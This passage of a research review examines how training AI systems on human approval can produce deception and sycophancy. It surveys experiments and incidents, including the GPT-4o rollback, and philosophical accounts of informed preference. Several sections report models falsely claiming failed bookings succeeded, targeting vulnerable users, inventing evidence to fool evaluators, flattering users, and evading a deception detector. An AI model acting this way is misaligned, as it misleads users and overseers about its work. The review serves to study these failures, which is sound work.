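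### Treating preferences as something the system helps to form

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever their developers intend. They treat alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop over time. In their account, the system's actions and the design of the interaction affect both the world and how people evaluate it. The Dynamic Reward MDP already allows for both effects, so framing the problem in control theory adds little by itself.

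Kanwal and Tran's description of what changes is more useful. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, while Carroll and colleagues leave θ undivided. After using an assistant, the woman might still believe in protecting nature but no longer think of herself as someone who looks after this river, and a developer who surveyed only her abstract values would miss that loss.

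Kanwal and Tran also set conditions on the whole course of a person's preferences instead of choosing one version of her to satisfy. Her preferences should develop coherently, from sound information and without manipulation, in ways that she endorses on reflection and that leave her better able to deal with an uncertain future. Ten years of wearing the glasses would fail these conditions even if she were content throughout. But the conditions can conflict, for instance when accurate information makes her preferences less coherent. Applying them also still requires the contested judgements about acceptable influence that Carroll and colleagues could not avoid.

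*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) departs further from preference satisfaction. Ruan imagines an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work, and argues that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their well-being, because a system may satisfy wants it helped create or narrow. Ruan would instead judge how valuable something is by how much it contributes to people's lasting capacity to flourish. On this view, the woman's indifference would not excuse leaving sewage in water where children swim. But somebody would have to decide what flourishing means, and might overrule her about her own life.

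Any approach that still consults the woman has to ask her what she wants, and Kanwal and Tran stress that asking can shape the answer. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical. An assistant could ask the woman whether she wants to spend more on a river that was clean for nine months of the year, or on one that had sewage in it for three. Both questions would be accurate, but the assistant's choice between them could affect her answer.

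## What has been observed in AI assistants

Lang and colleagues proved that training on approval can favour a system that hides its failures. Their proof assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data, so it does not show whether real language models learn to do this. Two research groups tested this in small language models in 2024, and researchers have since also studied assistants that millions of people use.

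### Experiments on small models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see this error, just as the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' main example can't see a suppressed CUDA error. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book anything, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

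In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. The researchers made only some of these users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when those details didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. A developer reading a hundred random conversations would expect to find about two with gameable users. The chatbot scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

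Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This raised the therapy chatbot's scores on the standard tests but barely improved its behaviour. The other was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

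The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward an assistant for encouraging a drug habit. It does show that a model can learn through training to pick out a small group of such people without anyone identifying them. Paid raters are harder to target, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

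In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people were fooled by a model's answers before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Another model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers checked these judgments against correct answers they already had.

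| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, preference model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than picking between the two answers at random. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

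Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

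### A dispute about the question-answering result

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They reran the experiment, intending to build on it, and the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then checked the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text the model received. The preference models didn't receive the passages at all, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded.

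Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and made some smaller changes, such as having the model reason before it answered. They tested this setup only with the general preference model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. This fairly describes some supervision, but the original paper didn't mention that passages were missing, and a developer who noticed this would probably treat it as a bug.

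Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept their other changes, the model learned very little, and its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. So the newer model or one of the smaller changes must also have made a difference, and it is unclear which. They found less serious cuts in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, and they would be surprised if these cuts explained most of the result there.

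The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces a model that fools evaluators, but the finding about people stands, since the evaluators had the passage and still accepted many wrong answers. The question-answering experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that training rewards convincing answers when the preference model can't check them against the passage. The preference model was in the same position as the woman by the river, who judged a report about water she couldn't see. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the passage, along with their other changes, answering correctly became a good way to score well.

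### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues note that training on approval has already gone wrong in products trained on user ratings. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, use of the assistant's memory of its users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

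OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

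Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as wrong.

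OpenAI therefore used approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. If users like being agreed with, such a trial will favour a model that has learned to agree with them, and it can't reveal the fault that training introduced. The testers could notice the fault because they compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave and with their own judgement.

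The post-mortem is a company's account of its own mistake, written within a week. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but this is unproven, and the other changes may have mattered too.

### Agreement in personal conflicts

OpenAI withdrew an unusually sycophantic version, but assistants still in use also agree with people a lot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models requests for personal advice and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done. One set of requests was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer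 in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a list that included deception, self-harm and irresponsible conduct.

The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

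These percentages cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On general advice questions, where the models endorsed users' actions 47% more often than people did, typically fewer than 900 of about 3,000 answers were that clear. Reddit votes also don't establish who is at fault, and as Cheng and colleagues say, they probably reflect American norms. But if a model's answers contradict a clear majority of readers half the time, always in favour of the person asking, they are unlikely to reflect independent judgement.

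Two experiments then tested how this agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the assistant either to agree readily or not to, and checked that the agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

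| Difference when the AI was sycophantic (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two versions by these ratings would therefore choose the one that left people less willing to make up with the other person in the conflict. Its responses mentioned that person less often and said less about how they might see things, which may partly explain the effect. An assistant can select information in this way without saying anything false.

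The second experiment is more realistic but provides weaker evidence of error. Nobody outside these conflicts had judged them, and some participants may well have been in the right, in which case the agreeable assistant told them the truth. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation, and people often fail to apologise even when they intend to. The effect on willingness to repair was about a third as large for people's own conflicts as for imagined ones, which suggests that people who know the facts of a quarrel are harder to persuade.

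Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that a single conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Cheng and colleagues chose the questions their models answered. Sharma and colleagues instead studied what users chose to ask, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form a false picture of reality, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their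 own, or hand over decisions and actions that should express their values.

The researchers call these risks *disempowerment potential* because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the user went on to believe or do. The most common severe risk of the three was a false picture of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers consider conservative, that would be about 76,000 a day. Milder cases were much more common in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% on health, compared with under 1% on software development, which accounted for some 40% of all use.

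When an assistant helped distort a user's picture of reality, it usually did so by validating what the user already believed. The next most common way was false precision, such as putting exact odds on something nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it, and in most of these cases the risk grew as the conversation went on.

The most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. When an assistant calls a user's former partner a narcissist, it has only the user's account to go on, and so does the model that later grades the conversation. Some of the people users complained about were presumably as bad as described, so the grading can detect unjustified confidence better than false beliefs.

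Opus 4.5 came within one grade of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four grades, and a one-grade error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise. The data come from a single provider, and two of the four researchers worked for it. The researchers published their grading instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants.

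### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also applied their grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was similar in every area of life, so it isn't just due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

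The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users said the assistant had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, then ended relationships or sent accusing messages. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average. Other users sent a message the assistant had written for them, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it with words like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their values in this way, or had taken on moral judgements that weren't their own, got far fewer thumbs-up than average.

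This fits the idea that people rate the apparent return. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the conversation went well, while someone who lost a friend over a message has seen the harm it did. The woman will keep pressing thumbs-up unless she finds out that her glasses are hiding the sewage.

But the comparison is partly circular. The researchers identified false beliefs by statements such as "thank you for saving the day Claude", and a user who writes that will probably press thumbs-up too. They identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, which go with a thumbs-down. A user who sent a disastrous message and never came back to say so wouldn't be counted among the harmful actions. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had identified the harmful conversations without relying on how the users felt about them.

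The study also can't tell us how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone looking for confirmation may be inclined to approve of any answer, and might have rated a gentle challenge just as highly. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly assigning people to one of the two kinds of response, and they still found higher ratings for agreement.

Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, so the release alone doesn't explain it. More users were also disclosing distress. Better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that risky conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

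### What a preference model rewards

Users' ratings affect an assistant only if its developer trains on them, usually by fitting a preference model to the ratings and then training the assistant against that model. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether such a model gives high scores to the same answers that users prefer. They used *best-of-N sampling*, in which an assistant writes N answers to the same request and the preference model selects the one it scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result, so raising N approximates training the assistant harder against that model, with less compute.

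Opus 4.5 generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit answers that support disempowerment, for instance by ending with the user asking the assistant to confirm a claim or make a decision. The test used the 360 most likely to elicit such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best of N answers. The share of its picks that supported disempowerment should rise with N if the model favoured such answers, as the thumbs ratings suggest users do, and fall if it penalised them.

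The preference model sometimes chose a bad answer when better ones were available, but it had no strong tendency to favor or avoid bad answers. Sharma and colleagues warn that the judging was noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference between them, and random errors of that kind would hide a real tendency either way. The requests were also designed to cause problems and don't represent normal use.

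Taken at face value, the result makes the thumbs ratings look worse than the preference model, which agrees with OpenAI's account that its main reward restrained sycophancy until the company added the ratings. It also means this preference model would do little to correct an assistant that already flattered people. A developer who wants fewer flattering answers needs something else in the training to discourage them.

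### Intent and harm

These studies show that the answers people approve of can differ from the accurate ones, in experiments and probably in at least one widely used product. They provide much less evidence about whether an assistant intends to mislead anyone. The GPT-4o episode can be explained without such an intention, because a model trained towards agreement will agree whether or not it represents the user as mistaken.

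Williams and colleagues looked for intent by letting a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before it answered. When it was about to encourage a vulnerable user, it nearly always wrote that this was for the user's own good, sometimes while proposing to manipulate them. Openly harmful motives were rare. The researchers compare this with people who think up good reasons for what they already want to do. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so they draw no firm conclusion from the notes.

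Earlier researchers had built a detector that used a model's internal activity to identify, almost perfectly, when a model with a deliberately planted fault was writing flawed code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their programming model, and it did little better than chance. Perhaps the model had no internal record that its programs were wrong, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong thing. In either case, developers can't assume that a method for catching planted deception will catch misleading behaviour that arises in training.

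How often assistants harm people is also uncertain. Among the 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in about 720 (0.048%), and signs that the user had taken an action they regretted or that didn't reflect their values in about 270 (0.018%). The researchers regard these as minimum figures, since many people would never report such things to the assistant. But the figures could also be too high, because when real cases are this rare, a grader that wrongly flagged only one in several thousand conversations could produce a good part of the total.

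Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much the assistant contributed, because most of these users already had their suspicions and some would have found encouragement elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations. Such studies could find regrets that people don't report to Claude, as when someone regrets a message a week later and tells a friend instead.

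## What people would reject on reflection

Regret is evidence that someone's earlier approval was a mistake, but people can feel it only if they learn the truth. The woman with the doctored water reports has no regrets because she believes the river is clean. To avoid this problem, an assistant could aim at her considered preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew about the sewage and the glasses and had time to think. She would almost certainly object to the deception, so the assistant would have no reason to fake the river.

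As Gabriel explains, targeting what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well avoids some faults of revealed preferences, since people choose things that harm them when they are ignorant, addicted or too drawn to immediate rewards. But a developer who adopts this target has to correct people's actual choices, using some theory of how information and better reasoning would change them.

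Even a perfect correction wouldn't remove every bad preference. As Gabriel notes, Hume held that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including hurting oneself or other people. A factory owner who knows everything about the river may still want to dump sewage in it. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out certain goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ones.

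### An adviser who knows everything

Peter Railton gave the best-known version of the idea in *Facts and Values* (1986). On his account, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid information about her actual situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, he gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

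The informed version of a person advises her uninformed self because the informed version's own wants would be a poor guide for someone who knows less. A woman who knew everything about the river wouldn't want a laboratory test, since she would already know the result, but she would want her uninformed self to order one.

David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a single adviser may be unable to know enough to compare different lives. She has to know what each life is like to live, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. For example, an adviser who remembers living in a city can't experience Amish life as an Amish person who has no idea what else society offers does. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But her preference among the lives might have changed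 from one life to the next, and her final judgment might not treat them all fairly.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people can appreciate depends on their character, so a cautious person and a reckless one can respond differently to the same facts. Someone able to appreciate every possible life might have little in common with the woman by the river, in which case it is unclear why she should care what that person recommends.

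Defenders of these theories can reply that most decisions don't require an adviser who has lived every life. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, and the woman needs to know what is in the water and what her glasses do. If several equally well-informed versions of her would disagree about whether she should become a nun, perhaps there is no fact about which life is best for her, but that wouldn't change the verdict on the doctored reports.

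Theories that define a person's good by her informed preferences also have to explain why information should matter. We correct for poor eyesight when judging a tree's height because the tree has a height however well we see it. But if things are good for people because people want them, David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005), why not use the wants they already have? Sobel, who by then defended such theories, replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information lets someone respond to an option as it really is. Suppose a woman favours clean water and approves of a river only because she wrongly thinks its water is clean. Sobel's reply is convincing for mistakes like hers, but it gives less support to deferring to an adviser whom years of study have turned into a different person.

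### Extrapolating from everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligent system should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would act where those wishes agree strongly enough and hold back where they conflict.

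He recognised that the extrapolation could go badly. A person's extrapolated wishes might contradict each other, the system might be unable to predict them, or they might be so far from her present views that nobody could explain them to her. The requirement of agreement partly answers Sobel's objection, because the system doesn't need one ideal viewpoint if many viewpoints support the same action. How much those viewpoints would agree on is an empirical question that nobody can yet answer.

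The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had roughly accepted the view that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he came to doubt that this view can supply an authoritative standard. One reason is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they can give different answers. Suppose one version of the woman studies the river's ecology and then meets the families who live on wages from the factory, while another meets the families first. Both end up with the same information, but their priorities may differ.

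Asking which procedure a person's idealised self would choose is circular, because she needs a procedure to identify that self. Yudkowsky's proposal faces the same difficulty, because he wanted the extrapolation to follow people's wishes about how to extrapolate. Carlsmith also worries that the view makes people passive. It treats a person's values as facts for her to discover about a hypothetical being, when in the end she has to decide what to care about. He still accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they value, and that they may choose to give weight to what imagined versions of themselves would say.

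A defender can answer that all reflection, including reflection about what to believe, starts from standards a person already has, yet we still try to correct our beliefs. This answer works best where the choice of procedure makes little difference. Any sensible procedure would include telling the woman about the glasses, and nearly all of them would lead her to reject the faked river. They might well lead her to different conclusions about how much she should spend on cleaning the real river.

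### A person with two selves

Developers can't consult an ideal adviser, but they can compare what people do with what they say when asked. Most of these comparisons come from social media feeds, which choose what to show people by predicting what will hold their attention. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled how behaviour and judgement can differ on such a feed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

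In the model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets an average value v from each item while still interested. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self wants to go on. Reading an item costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time. But with probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The averages for a visit are:

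value to the reflective self = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. If the value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | Average items per session | Value to the reflective self |
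|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| q = 0.8, p = 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |

A ten-item session can be worth 10 or nothing to the user, and a platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases. If the platform makes its content steadily more moreish, so that each item leaves the person wanting another, engagement rises until the person abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions is always worth exactly zero to the user. They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the failure comes from treating behaviour as preference and doesn't require greed.

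Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what hooks them. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, then with q = 0.8 the value of a visit rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55. It then falls to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions are longest. To tell whether more engagement is good for users, a developer would need to know where the content lies on this curve.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone might reply that the self who laughs at silly videos is at least as real as the one who wishes he had read a book. Their model also leaves out deception, since the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit is worth. The case of the woman by the river differs because her reflective self is the one reading the doctored reports.

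### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested in February 2023 whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about each of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

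The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings usually vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

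Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the recent tweets, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their answers. The gap is real but modest, and the result doesn't support the claim that people dislike most of what holds their attention.

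Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply, and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

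These comparisons have limits. The alternative feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also judged tweets one at a time in a survey rather than while scrolling through a feed.

A more recent experiment changed people's feeds to compare an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed users weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much, which suggests that users would hardly miss some of what engagement ranking promotes.

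### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

A person can also use a product while wishing it didn't exist, even when their impulses and reflection don't conflict. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question, assuming the other participating students at the university would also get an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. Some answers could have real financial consequences, which gave students a reason to be honest.

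*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the same team, adds answers to a direct question about whether students would prefer a world without the platform. For comparison, 5% wanted a world without map apps.

| Current users, averages for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others also get an offer | $39 | $37 |
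| Amount they would pay for all participants to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for all to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The amounts in the first and third rows are consistent because they apply to different situations. A student misses more by quitting alone, while her friends are still posting, than she would if everyone quit. In the study's framework, the value of using the platform while others use it equals the value of the platform's existence minus the value of being left out. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave than in a world without TikTok. The $79 is a rough figure because the students were considering a break on one campus, not the platform's disappearance.

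Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they would prefer to live without. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that even perfectly rational people with good self-control can be caught in such a trap. Continued use shows that someone prefers to stay *given that everyone else does*. An assistant that inferred from continued use that people were glad the platform existed would be wrong about many of them, however carefully they had reflected before opening the app.

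The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may like social media less than those who declined. On average, students gave the large-scale Instagram deactivation about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The two measures for TikTok also differ a lot. Many users would apparently pay for a month's break on campus but wouldn't want TikTok to disappear.

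### Why asking is not enough

These studies measure stated preferences, which are closer to considered preferences than clicks are but can still be far from them. The Twitter users answered right after reading each tweet, without being told whether it was accurate or what the ranking had left out. After a long discussion, they might still prefer fewer tweets from political opponents, since Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be deliberate. Or they might decide that they had been avoiding views they ought to hear, and we can't tell from the survey which is more likely.

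The students' answers also depended on the alternatives they were offered. A student who had only ever faced the choice of quitting alone could have sincerely said that she wanted to keep TikTok. The woman by the river would also sincerely say in any survey that she was happy with the water. She may have thought about it for a long time, but her picture of the river is mistaken.

### When to ask

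We could ask a user about a curated picture of the world before the curation starts, while it continues, or after she learns the truth. Her answers can differ between these times, and the pattern is different for a comforting lie. Suppose her brother dies in a hospital abroad, and she asks her assistant, which handles the hospital's letters, whether he suffered. The records describe a night of severe pain, but the assistant tells her that he died in his sleep.

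| Would she accept it? | Faked river | Comforting lie |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, if someone explained how it works | No | Some people would |
| While it goes on | Yes | Yes |
| After learning the truth | Probably not, unless she has stopped caring | Could go either way, and may change with time |

A person's acceptance of a deception while it is going on is almost no evidence that they would accept it on reflection, because anyone who knew enough to judge it would no longer be deceived. Thumbs-up ratings mostly come from people who are still being deceived. Their ratings are useful evidence about things they can judge, such as whether the display gives them a headache.

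Asking her beforehand works well for the river. She knows what she wants, the assistant hasn't yet had ten years to change what she wants, and the question is easy to understand. Her answer is less reliable for the lie about the death, since people often can't predict what they will want to know when they are grieving. Agreeing in advance can also spoil the comfort, because if she knows the assistant will report a peaceful death whatever happened, its report gives her no reason to believe the death was peaceful.

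People who accept a deception afterwards are better informed than they were at the time, but the deception may have changed them. If the glasses have left the woman indifferent to rivers, she may not mind when she learns about the sewage, but that is a poor reason to say the display was fine all along. Her gratitude for the lie deserves more weight if she says, years later, that she couldn't have coped with the truth that winter. But a system that aimed only at later acceptance could risk deceiving anyone who seemed likely to forgive it.

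Suppose she had always insisted on hearing the truth but was glad afterwards not to have heard it. The tests then conflict, and no further fact about her preferences obviously settles which answer should count. The assistant can usually avoid the conflict by telling her that it has the hospital's account and asking whether she wants to read it. She can then choose not to know without being given a false belief, and the assistant doesn't have to predict whether she will forgive anyone. No such compromise would make the faked river acceptable, because she wanted clean water.

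### Who informs the person who reflects

All of this assumes that somebody can inform her fairly. When the assistant controls most of what she learns, that assumption creates a problem:

1. To find out what she would want on reflection, somebody has to inform her and ask, or predict what she would say.
2. Her assistant supplies much of the information for either method.
3. What people conclude on reflection depends partly on what they hear and how they hear it.

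So the assistant can influence how people judge its conduct on reflection. The argument doesn't show that any assistant will do this, but training can encourage it. Suppose a developer rewards a system for answers that people endorse after reflection, and the system supplies the material they reflect on. Reflective endorsement is then another approval signal, and Lang and colleagues' argument applies to it too, because the reward depends on how things look to someone who has thought carefully about what the system showed her.

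The woman's considered preferences are what she would want with accurate information, so by definition they exclude the effects of false beliefs, but they can still depend on values the assistant has changed. At the start, the doctored reports about the river affect only the evidence about what she would want. But if years of seeing a clean river have changed what she cares about, even a perfect prediction of her considered preferences will reflect what the assistant did to her.

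The circle is weakest at the second premise, because even one good source outside the assistant's control, such as a test strip, can expose a fake. Independent sources are less useful for checking arguments than for checking facts. If the assistant has persuaded her that the money should go to a hospital, she can't use a test strip to find out which objections the assistant left out, and would have to hear from someone who disagrees.

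Other people can provide those objections, as long as their information comes from a different source. If each of five neighbours independently judges the water correctly 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five rely on summaries from the same assistant, they may all be wrong, and their agreement will make the woman more confident without good reason. Even neighbours who check the water themselves may not object, because they may have stopped minding the smell.

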